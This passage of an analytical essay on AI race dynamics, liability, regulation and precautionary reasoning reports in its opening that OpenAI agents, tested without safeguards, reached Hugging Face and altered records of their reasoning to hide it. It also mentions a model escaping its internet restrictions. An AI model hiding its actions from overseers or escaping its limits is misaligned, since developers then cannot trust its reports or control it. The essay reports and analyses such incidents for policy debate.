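Two companies' admissions about tests don't show how often staff use unprotected models for everyday work, and Chan and Manning can't easily find out because they don't work at either company. Manning said the Hugging Face agents had tried to hide what they had done by altering records of their reasoning, and Chan called the AI tools that investigators used to review those records "super, super unreliable". Even a company that wants to know what its models have done may therefore struggle to find out.

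The problem will become more serious if companies hand more of their research to AI. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), Chan, Manning and co-authors including Pachocki and Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimate that, at costs like today's, one leading developer's computers could run the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. They want governments to obtain information about how far companies have automated their research. Co-authoring the paper doesn't mean that Pachocki and Clark accept everything Chan said at the briefing.

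### Doubts about releasing the strongest models

On 24 November, Axios reported that many Anthropic and OpenAI employees no longer believed their companies' strongest internal models could be released safely (*Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*). Both companies reportedly had internal models that were far more powerful than their public ones and had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some insiders thought they could fix the problem, while others wanted training to stop.

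Anonymous employees can describe things they would lose their jobs for saying openly, but readers can't tell how many people "many" refers to or what the sources' motives are. Some public evidence supports this story. OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short in alignment tests, and another of its models had got past its internet restrictions that month.

OpenAI replied that its new safety requirements could slow releases. Anthropic said that it might slow down or hold models back, but that keeping a model inside the company doesn't make it safe. That is fair, and it makes Chan's complaint more important. Holding a model back prevents customers from misusing it, but could raise the risk of an escape if staff run it with fewer safeguards than a public version would have.

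### Do the companies exaggerate the danger?

Companies may gain from talking about danger. A slowdown could help the leading companies stay ahead, and a warning that a product might be too powerful to control also advertises the product. Analysts told the Associated Press that Anthropic and OpenAI seemed to want public favour and the power to set the terms of their own safety rules, according to PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026). TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* notes that China called the proposed slowdown a "Cold War tactic".

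Insiders also have reasons to play down the risks. A company that wants to sell a model has a reason to call it safe, and an employee who resigns in protest gives up a well-paid job. Statements that embarrass the speaker are therefore the most credible, such as OpenAI's admission that its staff missed repeated warnings. A company risks much less by saying in general terms that AI could be catastrophic.

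Some critics doubt the reasoning behind the warnings. Researchers have built programs that improve their own code or discover better algorithms, and people often cite these as early signs of runaway progress. Klainerman objects that such results don't demonstrate "a self-sustaining acceleration of general intelligence". He is right, but a precaution can be worthwhile well before anyone can demonstrate the danger.

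### Neglected defences outside the companies

In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan accept that AI will transform society and that its abilities will keep improving quickly. They take the automation of AI research seriously, but don't assume it will lead to superintelligence. They see a "growing chasm" between how well AI does on tasks with checkable answers and how well it does on open-ended ones. They think the pace of AI's effects will depend mainly on how fast people and organisations change.

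Kapoor and his colleagues therefore see a different safety shortfall from the one Coxon or Kokotajlo describes. They argue that the most neglected defence is societal resilience, the ability of institutions to withstand and recover from harm whichever model causes it. Examples include hospitals that can keep working through a cyberattack and checks on who buys the materials for a biological weapon. Such measures would still help if a company broke its promises or a thief stole a model. If they are right, AI companies could double their safety budgets without addressing the largest gap.

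Their argument is strongest for misuse, where society can prepare for attackers, and weaker for models inside the companies that build them. OpenAI's agents reached Hugging Face without any other organisation having to adopt them first, and a developer can automate its own research much faster than a hospital can replace its computers.

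## Models of why developers may invest too little in safety

The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* blamed competition for keeping their companies from slowing down. Economists have modeled how companies can end up taking risks that their own leaders consider too high.

### Harm to outsiders

A company that causes a disaster usually bears only part of the damage. Suppose a safety measure would cost an AI company $1 billion and lower the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000. The catastrophe would destroy the company, which is worth $500 billion, and cost everyone else $20 trillion. (These figures are invented.) The measure is worth $0.5 billion to the company, so a company that cares only about profit won't pay for it, even though it is worth $20.5 billion to society as a whole.

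The $20 trillion is an externality, so the company invests too little in safety even if it has no competitors and knows the risk exactly. Its managers might also die in the catastrophe, which gives them a personal reason for caution, but a selfish manager would count a few lives rather than billions.

### Liability beyond what a company can pay

One common remedy is to make companies pay for the harm they cause. In *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, Constantin (2026) reports that Trump's adviser David Sacks prefers product liability to a system of government approval, and that the European Union's strict liability rules start on 9 December.

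Liability works well when a company can pay for all the damage it causes. If an accident would do $50 billion of damage, a company worth $500 billion has to take all of that damage into account. But no company can pay more than it owns. In the $20 trillion catastrophe, the company would lose its $500 billion whether or not anyone sued, so liability gives it no further reason to buy the safety measure. Economists call a company that can't pay for the damage it causes "judgment-proof". Compulsory insurance could cover somewhat larger accidents, and insurers might charge careless companies more, but no insurer could pay out $20 trillion, and nobody would be left to sue after human extinction.

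### The reward for arriving first

Competition can weaken safety further. Suppose two firms are racing to develop a powerful AI system, and the winner gets a market worth $100 billion. Each can be careful or rush. If both do the same, each has an even chance of winning. If only one rushes, it has an 80% chance. The chance of a catastrophe that ruins both firms is 2% if both are careful, and each firm that rushes adds 10 percentage points. The table shows one firm's expected earnings, in billions of dollars.

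| | Rival is careful | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Firm is careful | 49 | 17.6 |
| Firm rushes | 70.4 | 39 |

For example, a firm that rushes against a careful rival expects 0.88 × 0.8 × $100 billion, or $70.4 billion. Rushing pays more whatever the rival does, so both firms rush and expect $39 billion each, although each would have expected $49 billion if both had been careful. The table also leaves out losses to anyone other than the two firms.

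Racing is not inevitable, however. Both firms would do best to be careful if a firm that rushed alone had only a 55% chance of winning, or if each firm that rushed added 40 percentage points to the risk instead of 10. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) describes a more detailed model, by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, in which two firms race forever if the risk is low but not if it is high.

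Even a high risk of catastrophe doesn't deter a firm from rushing if the firm thinks its own choice doesn't affect that risk. Suppose the firm believes the chance of catastrophe is 22% whatever it does, because somebody will build the system anyway. If its rival is careful, the firm expects $62.4 billion from rushing and $39 billion from being careful. Raising the 22% shrinks both amounts in the same proportion, so rushing still looks better. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches this conclusion in a formal model. Under standard investment theory, companies should delay an irreversible investment that might go badly wrong, but in this model they race as if the catastrophe didn't exist, however large it is.

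Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman published an influential early model of AI development races in 2016, which *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (2021) restates. In the model, each team gives up some progress for safety, the most advanced team wins, and the winner's safety level equals the probability of avoiding disaster. Suppose full safety costs one unit of progress, and the leading team is 0.2 units ahead. If the losers get nothing, the leader can choose a safety level of at most 20% and still be sure of winning, because at any higher level the second team could overtake it by being less careful. If a losing team still gets half the benefit of a safe outcome, this limit rises to 40%.

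These ideas have some experimental support. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), pairs of people repeatedly chose between safe and unsafe development without knowing when the race would end. Their early choices, their opponent's behaviour and the fear of falling behind all encouraged unsafe choices. Their general attitude to risk could not fully explain these unsafe choices. But people playing a simple game may behave differently from a company with a board, lawyers and safety staff.

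### Gan's model of three racing labs

Gan tried to estimate how much faster competing AI labs develop AI than they would under a common rule. The model covers a "takeoff period", which begins when AI can automate machine-learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Three labs each divide their computing power among three uses. At full speed, a lab puts 50% into research on more capable models, 5% into safety research and 45% into serving customers.

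Total computing power doubles every six months. Progress also speeds up as models improve, because they help with the research. Using four times as much computing power for research only doubles the pace.

The danger in any month depends on capability, speed and safety knowledge:

monthly hazard = [h(F) + k(F) × pace of progress] × e^(−S)

Here F is the capability of the lab's best model. The term h(F) is the danger of having a model that capable, and k(F) × pace is the danger of training stronger models whose properties nobody knows yet. The stock of safety knowledge, S, reduces both dangers. A year of safety research at the 5% share cuts the hazard at every later level of capability by about 64%.

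Slowing down gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also lengthens the time spent at each level. Delay makes a catastrophe less likely only if the extra research lowers the risk by more than the longer exposure raises it.

A catastrophe at any of the three labs destroys the value of all three. A lab that slows down therefore protects its rivals' value as well as its own, but it considers only its own third when deciding whether to do so. Slowing down also lowers its chance of winning a commercial prize. A one-year head start over two evenly matched rivals raises a lab's chance of winning from 33% to 55%.

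Gan calculates how much another month of delay must lower the total hazard before the labs would accept it. Under a common rule that maximises the three labs' combined value, 0.25% is enough to make up for receiving profits a month later. A racing lab would need three times that, 0.75%, because it counts only a third of the benefit. It would need another 7.5% to make up for its lower chance of winning the prize, for a total of about 8.3%. The two causes reinforce each other, because the prize would add only 2.5% if each lab counted all the hazard it added.

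| What the labs do | Computing power for capability research | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three labs race | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Three labs race, each with 25% for safety | 75% | About 16 months | 53.6% |
| Three labs choose separately, but arriving first brings no advantage | 0.33% | 55 months | 12% |
| Common rule with at most a year's delay | 7.7% | 30 months | 47% |
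| Common rule | 0.06% | 69 months | 5.8% |

Combining the common rule with a 25% safety share lowers the chance of catastrophe to 4.1%.

The 0.06% share would not amount to a complete stop, because total computing power is growing rapidly. If it really doubled every six months for 69 months, it would grow almost 2,900-fold, and 0.06% of it would then be more than three times what the labs used for capability research at the start.

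The common rule maximises value for the labs rather than for society. Gan leaves out the harm to everyone else, which would favour going even slower, and the benefits of AI to its users, which would favour going faster.

### Why the White House Accord doesn't slow the race

The White House Accord commits companies to safety controls and audits but sets no limit on speed, so in Gan's model each lab gains as much from speeding up as it did before. The audits might lead labs to do more safety research, but labs in the model respond to lower risk by racing faster. When every lab raises its safety share from 5% to 25%, the labs also raise their research share from 50% to 75%, which leaves nothing for customers. A real company is unlikely to give up all its revenue, so the model probably exaggerates this response.

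A voluntary promise to slow down would not work well either. If one lab cut its research to 0.06%, its rivals would slow only from 50% to 35%, and the chance of catastrophe would still be 57%.

The prediction about the Accord follows largely from Gan's assumption that audits affect only safety research. An auditor who found a serious fault might persuade a company's board to stop a training run or a release, which would slow progress. Companies have also delayed their own work without a common rule. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that Anthropic put off the main training of its next model by six weeks. Gan is right, though, that the Accord does not stop a rival from taking advantage of such a delay.

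### How much depends on the assumptions

Gan calls the numbers illustrative. The 18 months and the 75% come from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan made the prize just sensitive enough to a head start for labs to choose the 50% research share, and did not derive that racing speed from data about real companies. The model therefore isn't evidence that labs would race that fast.

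The next table changes one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Risk when labs race | Risk under a common rule |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 75% | 5.8% |
| Full-speed risk is 25% | 25% | 3.8% |
| Full-speed takeoff lasts 36 months | 75% | 3.8% |
| Safety research is twice as productive | 44% | 3.5% |
| Prize is 25% of the industry's value instead of 50% | 48.7% | 5.8% |

Racing is more dangerous than a common rule in all of these cases, but the gap varies from 21 to 71 percentage points. The race for the prize is the main cause of the gap at the baseline, where it accounts for about 65%, but not when the full-speed risk is 25%, where it accounts for 44%. These shares are averages over the two orders in which Gan can remove the prize and the externality. At the baseline, the prize accounts for 91% of the gap if Gan removes it first and 39% if second.

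If the full-speed risk is below about 11.8%, no version of the prize leads labs to choose 50% research. Even without a prize, they would go faster than that, because another month of delay would prevent so little harm. In surveys, AI researchers' median estimates of the overall risk are 5% to 10%, which is below this threshold. Gan reasonably replies that the risk in a full-speed takeoff should be higher than the overall risk, because the overall risk also counts futures without such a takeoff.

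The most important assumption is that safety research makes steady progress. In the baseline, half of the safety learning requires only time, not computing power. If delay produced no safety knowledge, it would only prolong the danger, and even a common rule would not slow the labs. Gan also assumes that more capable models are no better at safety research. If they are much better, slowing down could achieve less than the table suggests. Jones's estimate of how much to spend on safety has the same weakness, because nobody has measured how well the spending works.

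### When customers pay for safety

A very different model shows how competition can encourage safety. In *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, Tsoy (2026) considers one AI developer that sells access to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use a chatbot to answer customers. If the chatbot gives bad legal advice about a cancelled booking, the agency loses some reputation or pays a penalty. The agency can reduce such accidents by training the model on more safety data or by paying the developer for a safer model.

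A firm with fewer accidents has lower costs and can take business from its rivals, so each firm invests more in safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. Suppose five firms sell products that score 0.8 on Tsoy's scale of similarity, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose also that doubling the safety data halves the cost of accidents, and that the developer does little safety training itself. The formulas then imply that each firm uses about 1.9 times the amount of safety data that would maximise combined profit.

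Adding competitors does not always make products safer, because more competition also reduces profits. Each firm then has less reason to invest, and total safety investment can fall.

The developer has weaker incentives because its safety work helps every customer, but it receives only part of the benefit through the fees it negotiates. The customers might all gain by paying for more safety work, but each negotiates separately, so nobody arranges it. The developer may therefore invest too little even in this more optimistic model.

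Gan and Tsoy reach different conclusions mainly because the firms in their models compete in different ways. In both models, firms invest heavily in whatever takes business from rivals. Tsoy's firms invest in safety because their customers and regulators punish accidents, while Gan's labs invest in speed because arriving early helps win the prize and a catastrophe ruins all the labs together. Tsoy also explicitly excludes catastrophic risks and studies fairly small, frequent errors that more training data can reduce.

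Both models could be right about the same company. It might work hard to stop its chatbot from embarrassing a paying customer but do too little to contain an experimental AI that customers never see. The attack on Hugging Face fits this pattern, since OpenAI ran the test without the safeguards it uses in its public products. But one incident is weak evidence, and OpenAI had a research reason for switching the safeguards off.

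### Remedies the models support

Liability is most useful for accidents that companies can pay for and know how to prevent. In Tsoy's model, moving existing liability from the businesses to the developer changes only the fees, because the developer passes on the cost. Adding new liability increases safety investment if more safety work can prevent most of the accidents. Otherwise, it may reduce investment by making AI less profitable. A minimum safety standard can also help, though a very strict one might drive the developer out of the market.

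Another option is to make winning less valuable. Under a windfall clause, a developer promises in advance to share any extraordinarily large profits. This approach fits Gan's finding that halving the prize's share of the industry's value lowers the risk from 75% to 48.7%. But the effect depends on who gets the money. In the two-firm example, giving half the prize to charity would halve every payoff and leave rushing just as attractive relative to being careful. If the winner had to give 45% of the prize to the loser, both firms would do best to be careful.

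Gan also finds that labs would slow to the pace of the common rule if they all published their discoveries about capabilities immediately. No lab could then get ahead, and research by any lab would affect all of them equally. Real labs would probably publish late or keep some work private, and foreign rivals could use whatever they published. The danger in Gan's model is loss of control, so the model also leaves out criminals who might use the published methods.

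A common rule on speed deals with the race most directly, but somebody has to enforce it, because each lab would gain by secretly speeding up. An agreement among competitors to slow research could also raise antitrust problems, and Gan's rule covers labs in only one country.

### Amodei's proposals

In late November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) outlined a US law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the labs, speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and pacing the development of the most advanced models. According to VandeHei and Allen, labs would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and the government could block training or releases.

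Risk assessments and audits would mostly affect safety work, as the Accord does, while the waiting period would slow every lab at once. If the takeoff involved four generations of models, a 90-day wait for each would add about a year. In Gan's model, the best common rule with at most a year's delay lowers the risk from 75% to 47%. The comparison is rough because Gan's labs slow down throughout the takeoff instead of waiting between models.

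Amodei still opposes a general pause because he thinks it is infeasible, would delay great benefits and might let authoritarian states build powerful AI first. He also believes that a company can start a "Race to the Top" by setting a good example. When recruits choose Anthropic because of a safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. Competition for staff could plausibly spread practices that are visible and easy to adopt, as competition for customers does in Tsoy's model, but it is less likely to persuade a rival to give up months of progress. Amodei seems to agree, since he writes that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law".

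Other leading companies have asked for similar limits. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest labs endorsed a slower pace in September. On the same day as Amodei's essay, OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman proposed requiring labs to prove their safeguards before crossing each new capability threshold. Firms caught in a race would make such requests, because each would prefer everyone to slow down but would lose by slowing down alone. But firms that wanted to keep out new competitors might also make them.

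### The charge of regulatory capture

Sacks called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning that an industry shapes regulation for its own benefit. He argued that large labs can afford the fixed costs of complying, while companies that make many small custom models can't. In September he had said that fear of AI was "becoming a panic", according to CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* (2026).

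Sacks is right that fixed compliance costs weigh more heavily on smaller companies. If complying cost $20 million a year, it would add 0.05% to the annual costs of a company that spends $40 billion and 20% to those of a company that spends $100 million. The burden on smaller companies depends largely on which models the law covers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) reports his objection to a cutoff of 10²⁵ calculations in training, about a hundredth of what leading models use.

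A higher cutoff would exempt most small developers but still cover the leading labs, which would meet much of his objection. But smaller models can be dangerous too, especially if users can download them and remove the safeguards. The power to block models may also be fairly narrow. According to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026), an earlier draft from Anthropic would have blocked only models that threatened more than $1 billion of damage or more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. Small developers could still face the cost of showing that their models were below those limits.

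Even a law that favours large companies could reduce the risk. In Gan's model, the chance of catastrophe is 53% with two racing labs, 75% with three and 81% with four or five. Keeping out new labs would therefore make the race safer, though Gan doesn't count the higher prices or concentration of power that might result. Sacks's preferred alternative, product liability, would burden small developers less, but would give the largest companies little extra reason to prevent a catastrophe that would bankrupt them anyway.

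## When incomplete evidence justifies assuming the worst

Under product liability, a company can release an AI model first and pay for any harm later. The law that Amodei proposes would let the government block a model before it has hurt anyone. Blocking a model in advance relies on a pessimistic default, a rule to treat a system as dangerous until there is adequate evidence that it is safe. Such a rule will inevitably restrict some safe systems. Philosophers, economists and lawyers have proposed several tests for when the rule is justified despite those mistakes.

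### The probability at which a precaution pays

The simplest test compares expected costs. Suppose a precaution costs C and would prevent a loss of L, and the loss has a probability p of happening without it. Taking the precaution costs C for certain, while going without it costs p × L on average. The precaution is therefore worthwhile if

p × L > C, or p > C/L.

Before Challenger's launch, the possible loss was nearly $1.8 billion. If waiting for a warmer day cost $10 million (an invented figure), the ratio of cost to loss (C/L) was about 1 in 180. Waiting was therefore worthwhile if it lowered the chance of disaster by more than about 0.6 percentage points. A later statistical analysis estimated that it would have lowered the chance by 11 points.

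The larger a possible loss is, the less likely it has to be to justify a precaution. The next table applies the test to a precaution that costs $1 billion.

| Loss the precaution would prevent | Probability above which it pays |
|---|---|
| $2 billion | 1 in 2 |
| $100 billion | 1 in 100 |
| $20 trillion | 1 in 20,000 |
| The lives of 8 billion people, at $10 million each | 1 in 80 million |

Few precautions work every time. One that stops a tenth of attacks prevents only a tenth of the expected loss, so the probability of an attack has to be ten times as high to justify the precaution as it would if the precaution stopped every attack.

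The threshold also determines how strong the evidence of safety must be. If a precaution is worth taking whenever the chance of harm exceeds 1 in 1,000, a company should skip it only when it is at least 99.9% confident that the harm won't happen. *The Precautionary Principle and the Innovation Principle* (Kaivanto, 2025) equates "beyond a reasonable doubt", the standard for a criminal conviction in the United States, with more than 99% confidence. By that measure, if the potential loss is over a hundred times the cost of the precaution, a company needs stronger evidence to skip the precaution than a prosecutor needs to convict.

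The main objection to this test is that nobody may know p, but a rough range is sometimes enough. Suppose a safeguard costs $100 million and would prevent a loss of $200 billion. It is worth its cost if p is above a threshold of 1 in 2,000. If every credible estimate of p lies between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10, the safeguard is justified whichever estimate is right. But the test gives no clear answer when credible estimates fall on both sides of the threshold. For example, Jones's large safety budgets make sense at a 1% risk of extinction but not at 0.1%.

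### Big bang, low bar

The philosopher Huw Price wants a slogan for this kind of reasoning that is as memorable as "correlation is not causation". He suggests "big bang, low bar", meaning that the greater the possible damage, the less probable it has to be before people should take it seriously. He was responding to a 2023 editorial in *Nature* that called talk of an AI doomsday fearmongering and urged people to stop it.

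Drawing on the philosopher Heather Douglas, Price argues that experts who dismiss a risk of extinction must meet a much higher standard of proof than experts who warn of it, because wrongly dismissing the risk would be so harmful. An emergency room similarly accepts many false alarms about heart attacks, because missing a real heart attack could kill someone. A criminal court lets some guilty people go, because convicting an innocent person is worse. Price accepts that major figures take both sides of the argument about AI.

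Commercial aviation has about one serious accident in 10 million flights, and Price suggests this rate as a "very crude upper bound" on the acceptable risk from AI that could wipe out humanity. An expert who wanted to dismiss the danger would then have to be 99.99999% sure that such a catastrophe wouldn't happen. The comparison is crude because the aviation figure is a risk per flight, and Price doesn't say what period the AI figure would cover.

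*Nature*'s editors worried, in part, that talk of extinction distracts people from the harm AI is already doing. Price concedes that time and money are finite, but replies that good regulation has to deal with both present harm and the risk of extinction, and that early decisions about a technology can limit people's later options. He also answers the complaint that probabilities for AI are too uncertain to use. Risk management often relies on imprecise and disputed probabilities, and people who have to decide must use the estimates they have, because doing nothing is also a choice.

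Price's argument works best for precautions with small downsides. Research into a danger costs little, so even a very small probability of disaster can justify it. Giving up advanced AI for good could have an enormous downside. If a billion people died of diseases that AI would have cured, then even with 8 billion lives at stake, C/L would be 1 in 8. Price makes a strong case against ignoring the risk of extinction, but whether a particular precaution is justified still depends on its downsides.

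### Weak and strong precautionary principles

Governments have used a related rule, the precautionary principle, for decades. Kaivanto traces it to West Germany in the 1970s, where the government was dealing with acid rain and pollution of the North Sea. There are now more than twenty definitions, and these three show how far apart they can be:

| Version | What it demands | Main objection |
|---|---|---|
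| Weak (Rio Declaration, 1992) | Governments must not use a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible damage | A government can comply without taking any precautions |
| Strong (Wingspread Statement, 1998) | People should take precautions against threats to health or the environment even if science has not fully established the cause, and whoever proposes the activity bears the burden of proof | It covers minor harms and doesn't mention cost |
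| Super-strong (Blackwelder, 2002) | An activity must stop until scientific evidence shows that it will not do the damage | Nobody can prove that |

Turner and Hartzell (2004), in *The Lack of Clarity in the Precautionary Principle*, point out that someone who takes no precautions still complies with the weak version, as long as they don't give scientific uncertainty as their excuse. The philosopher Daniel Steel replies that even this version has consequences, because it counts against any decision method that needs numerical probabilities. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles*, which reports his reply, adds that governments have used a lack of proof as a reason for delay. By the time scientists had established that asbestos causes lung disease, it was often too late to prevent severe harm.

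The strong version of the precautionary principle shifts the burden of proof to whoever wants to go ahead. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this usually means proving safety to some agreed standard, though people often misread it as a demand for absolute proof. Shifting the burden also gives a company a reason to study its product's dangers, which it may prefer not to know about if it can sell the product until somebody proves it dangerous. The legal scholar Alessandra Arcuri has proposed sharing the burden, so that opponents would first have to produce some evidence of serious harm and the company would have to supply information about its product. This would suit AI well, because outsiders can often find grounds for concern but only the developer has all the test results.

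Some opponents of the precautionary principle want the opposite default. Kaivanto quotes the writer Adam Thierer, who would allow new technologies unless someone makes a "compelling case" that they will do serious harm, and would deal with any problems later. That rule is sensible for a chatbot that misquotes an airline's refund policy, because the company can correct the mistake, but not for a technology that could do irreversible harm.

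Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that governments already have a legal duty to take precautions against human extinction from AI. They base this duty on the human right to life and the precautionary principle, which they regard as a general principle of international law. They acknowledge that lawyers still debate the principle's exact content. Even if courts accepted the duty, a government would have to work out which precautions to take.

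### Damage, knowledge and remedy

The philosopher Neil Manson found the same three parts in every version of the precautionary principle. The damage condition is the kind of harm that matters, the knowledge condition is how much evidence there must be that the activity would cause it, and the remedy is what to do in response. A warning that AI could kill everyone supplies only the damage condition, so it isn't a usable rule until someone adds the other two parts.

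Turner and Hartzell, who build on Manson's analysis, distinguish four kinds of remedy. For a model that might help people make biological weapons, a company could decline to release it (abstinence), filter its answers so that an attack becomes less likely (prevention), help hospitals prepare so that an attack kills fewer people (mitigation), or set money aside for the victims (amelioration). These remedies differ so much in the burden they impose that evidence strong enough to justify a filter might be far too weak to justify withholding the model.

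They also find a problem with the knowledge condition. If very little evidence is enough to meet it, every risky activity counts as a threat. If the principle requires a lot of evidence, it no longer covers the uncertain cases it was invented for. They conclude that no version of the principle is both precise and plausible.

A partial answer is to let the threat, the evidence and the remedy vary together. The economist Alan Randall, whose work the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, proposes that stronger evidence and more serious threats should call for stronger remedies. He would also require less evidence for a remedy that is likely to reveal more about the threat. A company could then monitor a model on slight evidence of danger but would need better evidence to withdraw it. The principle remains imprecise until someone sets the levels of threat and evidence that justify each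 remedy.

### Preparing for the worst case

When nobody can estimate probabilities, one approach is to choose the option whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule decision theorists call maximin. It would be absurd to apply this rule everywhere. Suppose option A is worth 7 if things go well and 6 if they go badly, while option B is worth 15 or 5. Maximin selects A, because 6 is more than 5. But if there is a 99% chance that things go well, B is worth 14.9 on average and A only 6.99.

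In 2006 the philosopher Stephen Gardiner, drawing on John Rawls, proposed four conditions for preparing for the worst case in this way:

- Nobody can give reliable probabilities for the outcomes.
- The people deciding care little about what they could gain beyond the minimum that the cautious option guarantees.
- The options that maximin rejects could have unacceptable outcomes.
- The threat is realistic.

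Gardiner's everyday example is buying insurance. His conditions fit some AI precautions much better than others. Almost nobody loses anything valuable if a chatbot refuses to give detailed help with biological weapons, provided the filter rarely blocks legitimate research. Halting AI could mean giving up cures for major diseases, which most people care about a great deal. The second condition therefore supports narrow safeguards but makes it hard to justify a general halt using maximin.

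Critics also complain that the choice is trivial when all four conditions hold, since hardly anyone would risk disaster for a gain they barely want. *There is no core to precaution* (2009) objects that Gardiner's principle doesn't capture people's intuitions about precaution as well as he claims. The paper describes a range of precautionary practices in navigation and argues that nobody can rank them from weak to strong.

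The legal scholar Cass Sunstein is a leading critic of the strong precautionary principle, but he supports a version limited to catastrophic harms whose likelihood regulators can't estimate. It would allow special measures against such harms, though regulators would still have to consider what the measures cost and whether they create dangers of their own. Sunstein's version can apply even when people would lose something they value, so it covers more of the debate about AI than Gardiner's. Its weakness is that it leaves the hardest question, how much cost is too much, to the regulator's judgement.

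### Steel's consistency test

In his version of the principle, Steel fills in Manson's three parts case by case and then checks the result. As Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Philosophy and the Precautionary Principle* explains, a precaution passes Steel's consistency test only if the version of the principle that recommends it doesn't also recommend against it. If several precautions pass, Steel favors the cheapest, a requirement he calls efficiency.

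The rule "stop anything that might possibly cause mass death" fails because it both requires and forbids the same precaution. It requires a halt to AI because AI might possibly cause mass death. But it also forbids the halt, which might possibly cause mass death too, for instance if AI would have produced a vaccine in time to stop a pandemic.

Steel would raise the standard of evidence only as far as necessary to remove the contradiction. If the rule covers only dangers with a credible mechanism and some supporting evidence, it permits filtering a model's answers about biological weapons, because there is no comparable evidence that the filter would cause mass death. It probably also permits a six-month delay of one model. A permanent worldwide ban is harder to justify, because there is fairly good evidence that AI can speed up medical research.

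People can still manipulate the test by taking one side's harms more seriously than the other's. Steel begins by choosing a safety target, which is also a value judgement. But his test at least requires someone who wants a precaution to apply the same standard of evidence to its side effects.

### Precautions have risks too

Sunstein's main objection to the strong precautionary principle is that it is paralysing. Regulating and not regulating both carry risks, so a principle that forbids every risk forbids both. Precautions can cause deaths, as Japan's shutdown of its nuclear reactors did.

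Defenders reply that the objection works only if the principle applies to every risk and the risks on both sides are about equal. Most versions apply only to severe harm, and the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites historical case studies in which the harms were usually far from equal. The expected-cost test can also include the risks of a precaution. If a delay lowers the chance of a catastrophe by 1 in 1,000 but raises the chance of an equally bad one by 1 in 5,000, it lowers the overall risk by 1 in 1,250. The delay is still worthwhile if its other drawbacks are small enough.

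This reply is convincing when analysts can estimate both risks, but in AI they often can't. Slowing down careful developers might let a reckless one take the lead, and keeping a model inside a company might lead staff to run it with fewer safeguards. Nobody has reliable probabilities for either, so the objection remains serious for large interventions. It is much weaker against precautions such as better monitoring, which hardly change who builds AI or when.

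### Tiny probabilities of vast harm

Suppose an unarmed stranger demands your wallet and says he will use magic powers to kill a trillion people if you refuse. His claim is almost certainly false. But if he names a large enough number of victims, p × L will exceed the value of the wallet, however small p is. Philosophers call this problem Pascal's mugging. The expected-cost test seems to have the same weakness, since under that test we should spend $1 billion to avoid a 1 in 80 million chance of extinction.

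Some versions of the precautionary principle are even more vulnerable. The philosopher Martin Peterson has examined a rule that excludes an option if it has any chance of an outcome below some minimum. Almost every option has some chance of such an outcome, so the rule could leave nothing to choose.

Price accepts that the objection is reasonable in general but says it doesn't apply to AI, because the probabilities that experts give are "very far from tiny". The median estimates in the surveys of AI researchers, 5% to 10%, support him. But the relevant probability is the chance that a particular precaution would prevent the catastrophe, and that can be tiny even if the overall risk is large. Suppose the risk of extinction is 5% and a new reporting rule would remove one part in 100,000 of it. By this calculation, the rule saves 4,000 lives on average. But nobody could measure an effect that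 small, and the rule might just as easily raise the risk slightly by taking up safety staff's time.

Manson makes a similar objection to very weak standards of evidence. If a mere possibility of catastrophe is enough to require a precaution, the same standard would also forbid it, because somebody can always imagine the precaution causing a catastrophe. The objection resembles a well-known reply to Pascal's argument that people should believe in God to avoid the possibility of hell. The reply is that God might instead punish people who believe for selfish reasons.

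The best response is to require a credible mechanism for a threat before multiplying its probability by its harm. The philosopher David Resnik suggests judging plausibility partly by whether a threat fits with established knowledge and has precedents or close analogies. The mugger's magic fails every test, while a model that helps a trained biologist make a weapon passes easily. An AI that escapes human control and kills everyone is a disputed case. Agents have escaped from their test environments, which supports part of the mechanism, but the remaining steps depend on abilities that nobody has observed.

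### A default with no exit

A rule that restricts a system until its developer proves it safe is effectively a ban if no evidence could count as proof. The super-strong precautionary principle has this defect, because no number of successful tests can reduce the probability of failure to zero.

Toxicologists have a better model. When they lack good evidence about how a chemical affects people, they often divide the dose that was acceptable in animal experiments by 100. If the animals tolerated 50 milligrams per kilogram of body weight a day, the limit for humans would be 0.5. The factor of 100 is a precaution, not an estimate of how much more sensitive people are than animals, and regulators can replace it when they get better evidence.

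A temporary default is also much easier to justify than a permanent one. Suppose there is a 2% chance that a new model would cause $100 billion of damage, and abandoning it would cost $10 billion. The expected damage is only $2 billion, so abandoning the model is not worthwhile. But suppose a three-month delay costs $300 million and allows a test that catches 80% of dangerous models and never condemns a safe one. The test prevents $1.6 billion of damage on average. Its total cost is $460 million, including the 1.6% chance of having to give up a $10 billion product. The evidence that was too weak to justify a ban is strong enough to justify a delay. (These figures are invented.)

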